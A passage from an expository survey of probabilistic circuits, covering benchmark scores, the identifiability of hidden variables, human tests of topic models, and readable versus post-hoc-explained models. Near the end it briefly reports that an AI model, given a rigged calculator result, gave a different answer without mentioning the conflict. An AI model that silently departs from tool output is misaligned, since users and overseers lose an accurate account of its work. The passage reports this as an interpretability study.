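Wang and Van den Broeck also trained circuits on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the images reduced to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Each circuit modelled a patch of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 768 variables. The scores are in bits per dimension.

| Circuit | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | 4.35 | 4.12 |
| Squared | 4.26 | 3.98 |
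| Inception | 4.19 | 3.90 |

A difference of 0.09 bits per dimension adds up to 69 bits, or 48 nats, over the 768 variables in a patch. The squared circuit achieved this lead with the same number of weights as the nonnegative one. It is unclear how much of the lead came from subtraction, because Wang and Van den Broeck report no image scores for a squared circuit with only nonnegative weights. On the binary data, squaring without subtraction beat the plain circuit.

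The comparison with the Inception circuit is less even because that circuit used more computation. The search covered up to 64 states for each type of hidden variable, within a limit on computation. The best Inception circuit had 32 states outside the square and four inside it, and needed about 65,000 operations per record in each sum layer. The nonnegative circuit had 64 states and needed about 4,000. A nonnegative circuit with 256 states would have needed as much computation as the Inception circuit, but the search did not include one that large.

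Multiplying a sum of squares by a nonnegative circuit also combines both types of hidden variable, but takes less computation than an Inception circuit. When the two types have 32 and four states and the batch has 250 records, the product needs about a fiftieth of the operations. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari report that sums of squares are effective for estimating distributions and can scale to real-world data. Wang and Van den Broeck suggest that the product may fit less well than an Inception circuit, but it is not known whether it must be larger to represent the same distributions.

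### Scores after a lossy colour transform

The ImageNet scores above cannot be compared with the usual published scores for image models. Before training, Wang and Van den Broeck converted the red, green and blue values to a brightness value and two colour values, and rounded the results. The rounding gives several colours the same code, so the model has less to predict. For example, merging equally likely colours in pairs would lower a perfect model's NLL by one bit per pixel without improving the model.

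A reversible version of the transform avoids this problem because every colour keeps its own code, so every image keeps its probability. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2025) reports scores for the same kind of circuit with both transforms. On ImageNet32, the scores were 4.01 bits per dimension with the lossy transform and 4.62 with the reversible one. On ImageNet64, they were 3.74 and 4.33. The choice of transform changed the score by about 0.6 bits per dimension, several times the gap between nonnegative and squared circuits.

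### Making nonnegative circuits larger and easier to train

Better training can improve a nonnegative circuit more than squaring does. On ImageNet32 with the lossy transform, an earlier nonnegative circuit trained with expectation-maximisation (EM) scored 4.82. Latent variable distillation, which Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck introduced in 2023, lowered the score to about 4.38. It uses an existing deep generative model to guide what the circuit's hidden variables represent, and the circuit remains nonnegative. This 0.44 improvement is almost five times the gap between the nonnegative and squared circuits in the table. Wang and Van den Broeck's nonnegative circuit reached 4.35 without distillation, using the gradient optimiser Adam.

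Zhang and colleagues instead made it cheaper to add hidden states. If each hidden variable has $h$ states, an ordinary sum layer multiplies a list of $h$ numbers by a matrix with $h^2$ weights. They replaced this matrix with a Monarch matrix, which works in two steps:

1. Arrange the $h$ numbers in a square grid with $\sqrt h$ rows and $\sqrt h$ columns, and multiply each column by its own small matrix.
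2. Multiply each row of the result by its own small matrix.

There are $2\sqrt h$ small matrices with $h$ weights each, so the layer has $2h^{3/2}$ weights. With 262,144 states, this is about 268 million weights, compared with 69 billion in a full matrix. All the weights are nonnegative, and the two steps are two sum layers in a row, so every hidden state still has a probability and EM still works.

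The idea of using Monarch matrices came from multiplying circuits. The product of two nonnegative circuits is a larger nonnegative circuit, and each of its sum layers is a Kronecker product of the original layers. Squaring a nonnegative circuit, which helped on all 20 binary data sets, is the special case in which the two circuits are identical. Monarch matrices extend this method by keeping the same layout without requiring the small matrices to be copies of each other.

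With 16,384 states per hidden variable, the Monarch circuit's lossy scores of 4.01 and 3.74 were the best of any circuit in the comparison, including Wang and Van den Broeck's squared and Inception circuits. The Monarch circuit was far larger than the others and modelled smaller patches, of 8 × 8 pixels. But the result shows that enlarging a nonnegative circuit can make up the difference. A squared circuit is harder to enlarge because, with full matrices, the computation needed for its normaliser grows with the cube of the number of states.

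The results on text were similar. Text8 is a benchmark of English text with 27 symbols (the letters and a space), which the models process in 256-character pieces. A hidden Markov model with 32,768 states scored 1.69 bits per character, and a Monarch version with 524,288 states scored 1.57. Zhang and colleagues also ran the code that Loconte and colleagues published for their squared circuits, which scored 3.17. A gap that large probably reflects differences in size and tuning more than any weakness of squaring.

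Optimisation also affects these models' scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a three-step version of the Monarch model both from random starting values and from the product of three smaller, already trained models. With 32,768 states, starting from the product improved the score from 1.88 to 1.81. The model was the same in both cases, so the random start had left some of its capacity unused.

### Comparison with neural models

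Circuits of both kinds usually have a higher NLL than neural generative models, especially on data with many variables. Peharz attributes the difference to the fact that circuits are designed to guarantee exact inference, while most other probabilistic models are designed to be as expressive as possible.

On the tabular datasets, the real squared circuit was only 0.03 nats behind the neural spline flow on Power, which has six variables, but 29 nats behind on BSDS300, which has 63. Its lead over the nonnegative circuit on BSDS300 was 5 nats. The squared circuit did beat some older neural models. On Power, Gas and Hepmass, its NLL was lower than that of MADE, an autoregressive network that predicts each variable from the ones before it.

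An importance-weighted autoencoder from 2016 scored better than all the circuits on 12 of the 20 binary data sets, and a circuit scored best on the other eight. The circuits' largest lead was on DNA sequences, where the complex Inception circuit scored 79.77 nats and the autoencoder 94.56.

For images, the table compares the Monarch circuit's reversible-transform scores with those of three neural models. RealNVP and Glow are normalising flows, and VDM is a diffusion model.

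| Data set | VDM | Glow | RealNVP | Monarch circuit (nonnegative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet32 | 3.72 | 4.09 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| ImageNet64 | 3.40 | 3.81 | 3.98 | 4.33 |

With the lossy transform, the same circuit scores 4.01 on ImageNet32, which would seem to beat both flows. The only scores for Wang and Van den Broeck's squared and Inception circuits also use the lossy transform. If it affected them as much as it did the Monarch circuit, they would score about 4.9 and 4.8 on ImageNet32 without it, worse than all three neural models.

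Circuits are more competitive on text. On Text8, the Monarch model scored 1.57 bits per character, which was better than two flows (1.88 and 1.80) and the diffusion model D3PM (1.61) but worse than SEDD, a later diffusion model (1.47). The diffusion scores are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. The Monarch model also generated text about 200 times as fast as D3PM.

The gap was wider on the One Billion Word benchmark, where the vocabulary was 8,192 word pieces instead of 27 characters. Researchers usually report results on it as perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token. Perplexity was 190 for the Monarch model, 321 for the ordinary hidden Markov model, at most 138 for D3PM and at most 40 for SEDD. The Monarch model's NLL was therefore at least 1.55 nats per token higher than SEDD's. The neural models in the image and text comparisons date from 2017 to 2024, so current ones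 are probably further ahead.

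## Can the hidden variables of a nonnegative model be trusted as an explanation?

The hidden states of a nonnegative model have probabilities, but they can still be arbitrary or too numerous to read, or stand for causes that do not exist.

### One table with many explanations

An explanation is of little use if a very different one fits the data equally well. The parameters of a model are identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines them uniquely, up to renaming the hidden states. A model with ten hidden states has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent sets of parameters that differ only in the names of the states, but this is harmless because they all give the same explanation.

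With only two observed variables, the problem is more serious. Suppose two bits have the joint distribution

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.34&0.16\\0.16&0.34\end{pmatrix}$$

One explanation is a hidden fair coin flip, $h$, which each bit copies with probability 0.8. The probability that both bits are 0 is then 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. Another explanation is that the first bit always equals $h$ and the second copies it with probability 0.68, since 0.5 × 0.68 is also 0.34. As matrices, these two nonnegative factorisations are

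$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.34&0.16\\0.16&0.34\end{pmatrix}$$

Infinitely many other explanations fit the same table. If the first bit copies $h$ with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the table depends only on the product $(2a-1)(2b-1)$, which is 0.36 here, so $a=0.9$ and $b=0.725$ also work. No amount of data can distinguish these explanations, yet they can give different probabilities for $h$ in an individual record. Of the two earlier explanations, when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, the first gives $h=1$ a probability of 0.5 and the second makes it certain.

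Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain the cause geometrically. They treat each column of the table as an arrow from the origin. The columns of the first factor must form a wedge that contains both arrows and stays inside the positive quadrant. All the entries of this table are positive, so the arrows lie strictly inside the quadrant, and each edge of the wedge can shift, which means more than one wedge fits. If the two bits always agreed, the arrows would lie along the axes and only one wedge would fit.

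The freedom grows quickly with the number of hidden states. For a typical two-way table with $r$ hidden states, Kubjas and colleagues give the dimension of the "space of explanations" as $r^2-r$. This is 2 for the example above, one for each edge of the wedge, and 90 for ten states. Topic models have the same problem unless they add further assumptions, because a table of words and documents is also a two-way table.

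### What makes the hidden states unique

Zeros in the data can remove the freedom. Donoho and Stodden studied images made of several parts, each of which can be in several positions, and proved that the nonnegative factorisation is unique under three conditions:

- Each image is a sum of nonnegative parts in particular positions.
- Each position of each part has a pixel that no other part or position lights up. This condition is called separability.
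- The data include every combination of positions.

They tested the result on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the result's conditions because it never moves. Every image shows each limb in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four positions of one limb gives the same images as adding it to those of another.

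The third condition is hard to meet, since ten parts with four positions each would require over a million images. Separability alone seems easier to meet in practice. In text, it means that each topic has at least one word that no other topic uses.

A third observed variable can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose a third bit copies $h$ with probability $c$, independently of the other two given $h$. The data now determine three products, $(2a-1)(2b-1)$, $(2a-1)(2c-1)$ and $(2b-1)(2c-1)$. If all three are 0.36, multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2=0.36$. So $a$ must be 0.8, or 0.2 if we swap the names of the states, which rules out the version in which the first bit always equals $h$.

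This is a special case of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied to many kinds of model. Take three observed variables that are independent given a hidden variable with $r$ states. For each observed variable, write a matrix with one row of probabilities per hidden state, and let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If every state has positive probability, the parameters are unique up to renaming whenever

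$$I_1+I_2+I_3\;\ge\;2r+2$$

In the example with three bits, both sides equal 6. The theorem also covers a hidden bit that is not fair.

With more than three observed variables, one can collect them into three groups and treat each group as a single variable. Allman and colleagues show that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ binary variables are enough for $r$ hidden states, which is 7 variables for eight states and 21 for 1,024. For a hidden Markov model, the groups are the observations before, at and after some position, and $2r-1$ consecutive binary observations are enough.

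These results are generic, meaning that they hold for all parameters except a set of measure zero. The exceptions include models in which two hidden states produce outputs with the same probabilities, because we can then move probability from one state to the other without changing the distribution of the data. Counting parameters is not a safe substitute for the theorem. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden states and four binary variables whose parameters are not identifiable, even though it has only 14 parameters and a distribution over four bits has 15 free numbers. The model's distributions fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the parameters give the same distribution.

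Kruskal's theorem also explains why Akamatsu and colleagues could recover the copying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in their artificial tree. Every hidden bit except the top one joins three branches, which are independent given that bit. The top bit joins only two, so its probabilities have the same freedom as in the two-bit table. *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021) applies the theorem to models with several layers of hidden variables, and *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) applies it to models with several binary hidden variables, provided each has at least three observed children.

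All of these theorems assume that the modeller knows the exact distribution of the data, and Allman and colleagues also assume a known number of hidden states. In practice, the modeller has a finite sample and often guesses the number of states. Two states that behave almost identically may then be impossible to tell apart, even when a theorem applies.

Many useful answers do not depend on the choice of factors. In the two-bit table, the probability that the second bit is 1 given that the first is 1 is 0.68 under every explanation. This is a good reason to trust exact queries about observed variables, but squared models allow the same exact queries, so it does not favour nonnegative models. A better reason to prefer them is that the modeller can check conditions such as Kruskal's before relying on a hidden state. No such check exists for the shared indices of a Born machine, because their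 states have no probabilities to recover.

### Parts of faces

Even a unique hidden state may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The best-known evidence that nonnegativity helps comes from Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999). They factorised 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, into 49 basis images. With nonnegative factors, the basis images resembled mouths, noses and other parts of faces. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, produced ghostly whole faces, many with no obvious visual meaning. Lee and Seung argued that a model that can only add must build a whole from parts.

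They also factorised encyclopedia articles into 200 groups of related words. The word "lead" had a high weight in two of them, with "metal" and "copper" in one and "person" and "rules" in the other. So the method separated two meanings of the word without labels.

Lee and Seung did not claim that nonnegativity was sufficient for learning parts, and they warned that the method might fail on objects seen from very different angles. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced the parts on the original face photographs, but the same method produced whole faces instead of parts on a second set. Earlier researchers had found the same thing and attributed it mainly to the poorer alignment of the faces in the second set.

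Hoyer's remedy was to control how many pixels each basis image uses. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixels, sparseness is

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i|x_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

Sparseness is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and 1 if only one is lit. If the lit pixels of a 19 × 19 image are equally bright, a sparseness of 0.5 means that 100 of the 361 pixels are lit, and 0.75 means that about 30 are. As Hoyer raised the sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75 on the second set, parts of faces replaced the whole faces.

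Conversely, on the original photographs, a sparseness of 0.2 turned the parts back into whole faces, although every number in the model was still nonnegative. The parts therefore depend on the data and on a setting the researcher chooses, as well as on nonnegativity. *Solving NMF with smoothness and sparsity constraints using PALM* (2019) reports a similar result, with fused faces without a sparsity constraint, and foreheads, hair and cheekbones with one. The sparse version approximated the photographs almost as well as the version without the constraint.

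These results support the defenders' claim that sparsity can make hidden variables easier to recognise with little downside. But the researchers judged the parts by eye, and a basis image that looks like a nose may still be a poor account of how faces vary.

### Do people recognise the topics?

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested the hidden variables of topic models on people instead of relying on researchers' impressions. In these models, each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over words. Researchers had usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood and shown a few sensible-looking topics as examples.

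Chang and colleagues compared three models. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA) fits the mixture of topics in each document separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) adds a prior distribution over the mixtures, under which the topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model uses a prior that allows some topics to occur together often. They trained each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and on 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge.

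The first task was word intrusion. Each participant saw six words in random order and had to pick the one that did not belong. Five were the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, called the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". A topic's score is the fraction of people who find the intruder. If the topic has no clear theme, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right.

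The second task, topic intrusion, tested whether the model had assigned sensible topics to a document. Participants saw the title and first few sentences of an article and four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the article's most probable topics, and the fourth, the intruder, was chosen at random from its improbable ones. Participants had to find the intruder. The score compares the probability the model assigned to the true intruder with the probability it assigned to the topic the participant picked. A perfect score is zero, and the score is strongly negative when the participant picks a topic to which the model assigned a high probability.

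Eight paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did each set of tasks. The table shows the held-out NLL in nats per word for comparison with the human results.

| Articles and number of topics | pLSA | LDA | Correlated topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 50 | 7.338 | 7.321 | 7.334 |
| New York Times, 100 | 7.283 | 7.276 | 7.265 |
| New York Times, 150 | 7.238 | 7.248 | 7.247 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | 7.538 | 7.526 | 7.533 |
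| Wikipedia, 100 | 7.475 | 7.463 | 7.439 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | 7.436 | 7.427 | 7.387 |

The correlated topic model had the lowest NLL in three of the six rows, more than either of the other models. It also did best on a second measure, the average rank the model gave to the words that occurred, in five of the six. Yet it generally did worst on both human tasks. LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Trend lines across the models showed that agreement with people fell as likelihood rose.

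Participants had little trouble with some topics, such as one about painting whose words included "artist", "gallery" and "museum". Another topic combined "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican" with "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, but the model had included that word in the topic. In the topic intrusion task, an article about the Lindy Hop (a dance) was easy, while one titled "Book" was hard because it touched on history, science and commerce.

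The experiment shows clearly that a better likelihood does not guarantee more coherent topics, but it is weaker evidence that a better likelihood makes topics worse. The models differed by less than 0.05 nats per word in every row, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that word intrusion may be unfair to the correlated topic model, because the intruder can come from a closely related topic and fit in with the other words.

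All three models are readable by the definition used so far, since their topics and mixtures are probabilities. Yet they differed in coherence, and choosing the one with the lowest NLL would often have meant choosing the one people understood least.

### Later tests of topic models

After 2009, researchers largely replaced likelihood with automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers that proposed neural topic models and found that none had tested coherence on people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic. They calculated that eight people per topic, the number Chang and colleagues used, was too few to detect differences reliably.

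A neural model called D-VAE was the clear winner on the standard automatic score, but not in people's judgments. It did better on word intrusion, but LDA got better ratings for how related its words were. Even the best automatic scores showed a significant difference about a fifth of the time when people's judgments showed none. One reason is that obscure topics get higher automatic scores. Participants knew the words in LDA's topics more than 90% of the time, compared with 70% for D-VAE.

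The comparison is also relevant to nonnegativity because LDA requires its topics to be probability distributions over words and D-VAE does not. If that requirement alone made topics easier to understand, LDA should have done better than D-VAE on both tasks. The models differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence.

A hidden variable can also fail the word intrusion test even when it captures a real pattern in the data. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23% of participants found the intruder. But the topic accurately described the newspaper's property listings, and someone who knew the newspaper would probably have recognised it.

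Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a test closer to how social scientists use topics. Each participant reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, writes a label for it, and then judges how well seven other documents fit the label. LDA did at least as well as a newer neural model and a clustering method. On Wikipedia articles, agreement between participants about LDA's topics was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, agreement was 0.31, and the other two methods did little better. So whether a topic has a clear meaning depends on the documents and the reader as well as on the model.

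In defense of nonnegative models, these tests are possible only because a topic has a list of probable words to show people. Modellers can use the tests to find and discard meaningless hidden states. But each new model needs its own test, because nonnegative parameters do not guarantee that its hidden states are meaningful.

### When a model is too large to read

A doctor could check all five numbers in the flu model, but reading the 268 million weights of the Monarch layer described earlier would take eight and a half years at one weight per second.

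*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. The third kind concerns the training algorithm, for example whether we can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

The flu model is simulatable and decomposable. The Monarch layer is not simulatable and is decomposable only in a formal sense, because "state 9,018 leads to state 1,734 with probability 0.02" explains nothing unless someone knows what the states mean. Lipton similarly argues that large enough linear models and decision trees can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Training nonnegative models is not fully transparent either, since expectation-maximisation can stop at different solutions from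 different starting points.

Even small transparent models do not always help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it calculated its predictions.

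Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

These were linear models without hidden variables, and the participants were not experts, so the result may not apply to a statistician studying a small graphical model. But it undermines the assumption that people catch more errors simply because they can see the parameters.

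The defenders' best reply is that users don't have to read all the weights. They can instead ask a specific question, such as the probability of flu given a cough and a fever, and compare the exact answer with medical records. The apartment experiments did not test this use. But the answer is exact only relative to the model, so it will be wrong if the model is wrong.

### Hidden causes that do not exist

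A model's hidden states can be unique, recognisable and readable but still false. Suppose three friends vote yes or no and influence one another directly. Each pair that agrees multiplies the weight of the outcome by 1.803. After normalisation, each of the two unanimous outcomes has probability 0.26, and each of the six split outcomes has probability 0.08.

A modeller might assume that the friends never talk and all read the same newspaper. The newspaper recommends yes or no with equal probability, and each friend follows it with probability 0.8. The chance of three yes votes is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26, and each split outcome again has probability 0.08. The two models give exactly the same distribution.

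The newspaper model satisfies Kruskal's condition, so its probabilities are unique up to renaming. However, they are unique only among models with the same graph, and their uniqueness does not show that there was a newspaper. More votes of the same kind could not reveal the mistake, but an experiment could, because persuading one friend to change their vote would affect the others only if the friends influence each other.

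This can also happen in a model trained on real data. The carnivore tree wrongly placed the red panda next to the bears, and it included a hidden ancestor for that group, with mutation probabilities.

Solus (2026), in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, treats the choice of graph as a problem to solve before interpreting the parameters. A modeller needs to know which other graphs could produce the same distributions. If one of them lacks an edge that the chosen graph has, the parameter on that edge may not describe a real dependence. Solus also describes a more cautious notation, in which a two-headed arrow between two variables means that they share an unobserved cause. The notation leaves out how many states the cause has and how probable each one is.

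Defenders can reply that a graph makes its assumptions explicit, so data can sometimes refute them. Suppose four friends vote while sitting around a table. Each influences only the two next to them, and each agreement between neighbours triples the weight of an outcome. The correlation is 0.59 between neighbours and 0.47 between friends who sit opposite each other. If a single newspaper explained all the votes, the correlation between any two friends would be the product of two numbers, one for each friend. We could then split the four friends into two pairs, multiply the two correlations, and get the same result however we paired them. Pairing neighbours gives 0.35 and pairing opposites gives 0.22, so one binary hidden cause cannot explain the votes.

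A test like this works only if there are distributions the model cannot represent. Kaplan, Nordman and Vardeman (2016), in *Properties and Bayesian fitting of restricted Boltzmann machines*, point out that a restricted Boltzmann machine with enough hidden units can approximate any distribution over its observed variables. Maximising the likelihood then tends to produce a model that reproduces the training set. Its hidden units still have probabilities, but they may do little more than record which training examples the model has memorised. Kaplan and colleagues also found that these machines can put nearly all their probability on a few outcomes, which makes them poor descriptions of how varied data arise.

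Sparsity therefore makes a model easier to test as well as easier to read. A graph with few edges and few hidden states can represent fewer distributions, so data are more likely to contradict it if it is wrong.

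## Is it better to build a readable model or to explain an opaque one afterwards?

A readable model is usually the better choice if it fits the data as well as an opaque one, because it doesn't need a separate explanation. For photographs and text, no readable model fits that well, so anyone who wants to understand the strongest generators has to explain them after training. These explanations have improved quickly since 2025, but it is still hard to tell which of their individual claims are true.

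### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for readable models is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the rest, and the user may not know which those are.

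An explanation can also match a model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect, and alleged that they depend on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores that COMPAS may have calculated without it.

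An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, but they don't show how the classifier uses those pixels. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

People often accept these problems because they expect a readable model to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found the list, CORELS, minimises

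$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must lower the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models can be accurate. A finite dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but a readable additive model did just as well and won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most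 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a model, but not to every statement about one. "This score does not use race" could be true without reproducing any scores, and an auditor with access to the model could test it by changing the entry for race. The Rashomon argument is a conjecture about many datasets, so it may not hold for a particular one. Rudin also concedes that readable models take more expertise to build, and that finding the best sparse model is computationally hard in the worst case.

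### Does the argument apply to generative models?

The argument about accuracy does not apply well to generative models. A model that predicts arrests outputs one yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't need to use most of what is known about a person, but a generative model has to assign a probability to the whole record. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a model that leaves out the dependence between them has a lower likelihood.

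On the benchmarks described earlier, readable models performed nearly as well as neural networks on a small tabular dataset but far worse than the best models on text. Rudin's proposed rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs equally well, so it would not ban opaque text generators even if it applied to them.

Rudin's image example is a classifier. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. The final sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still computes the similarities, and classifying a bird is much easier than modelling every pixel of its photograph.

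The point about faithfulness applies fully to generative models. A simple model that imitates an image generator may produce similar pictures by a different process, just as ProPublica's model reproduced scores with a different formula.

### What a readable model can answer exactly

A classifier learns the probability of a label given all the features. As Peharz notes, it cannot predict some of the features from the others while ignoring the label. A circuit models the joint distribution, so it can make both kinds of prediction. This is useful because many explanations depend on what a model would predict if some of its inputs were unknown.

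Attribution, for example, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. In the flu model, the probability of flu is 10% before any symptoms are known, 47.1% given a cough, 60.9% given a fever, and 92.6% given both. A cough therefore adds 37.1 percentage points if we learn about it first and 31.7 if second, for an average of 34.4. A fever adds an average of 48.2. These averages, known as Shapley values, sum to the total change of 82.6 points.

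Attribution methods for opaque classifiers often fill in a missing feature with values from other records, which can create combinations that never occur. A circuit instead sums over the feature's possible values. Each sum is exact, but 20 symptoms have about a million subsets, so averaging over them may still require sampling.

Another use is recourse, which means telling someone how to reverse an unfavourable decision. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, start with a circuit for the people who got a favourable outcome, $p^+$. For a rejected applicant $x^-$, they lower the probability of records that would require large or numerous changes:

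$$\tilde p(x) \propto p^+(x)\,\exp\big(-\delta\,\lVert x-x^-\rVert_1-\nu\,\lVert x-x^-\rVert_0\big)$$

The first penalty measures the size of the changes and the second counts them. Both are sums over features, so the exponential is a product with one factor per feature. One can multiply each factor into an input node and then update the sum nodes' weights. The resulting circuit has the same graph and needs no retraining.

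Suppose approved borrowers form two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group has savings and half have a job, while everyone in the second has a job and a fifth have savings. A rejected applicant has neither. If each change halves a record's probability, the new circuit assigns probability 48% to only getting a job, 30% to only building up savings, and 21% to doing both, compared with the 35% of approved borrowers who have both.

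The circuit can also hold fixed any feature the applicant cannot change, such as age. But it describes approved borrowers, not the lender's classifier, which may still be opaque. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan therefore draw samples and discard any that the classifier would reject or that break known causal rules. A related method, *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026), searches for the most probable record that meets all the constraints. The circuit gives exact likelihoods here too, but the search is hard, so a neural network proposes approximate answers.

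### Taking an opaque network apart

Post-hoc work on language models mostly studies activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

The coefficients $f_i$ are usually nonnegative, and for any one input most of them are zero. Researchers name each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is largest. The decomposition resembles nonnegative matrix factorisation, but the directions $d_i$ have both positive and negative entries, so features can partly cancel. The coefficients are also not probabilities of hidden states.

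Sparse autoencoders can miss concepts that the network represents, and their features are sometimes difficult to name. Even a convincing name is weak evidence that the explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

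Circuit tracing is meant to show how features affect one another. It replaces part of the network with sparse features and graphs their influence on a single output. When Anthropic researchers introduced the method in March 2025, their replacement network predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases. They said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also include unexplained error terms that make up the difference between the two networks.

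Researchers can still use the method to answer specific questions. In one test, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" then outweighed one for "ends in 92".

Some researchers now argue that explaining a model may not require a second one. The field turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

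*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, opaque networks are closer to readable models than most people assumed. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and a description of every neuron would still be far too long to read and would not provide exact marginals.

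### Translating activations into text

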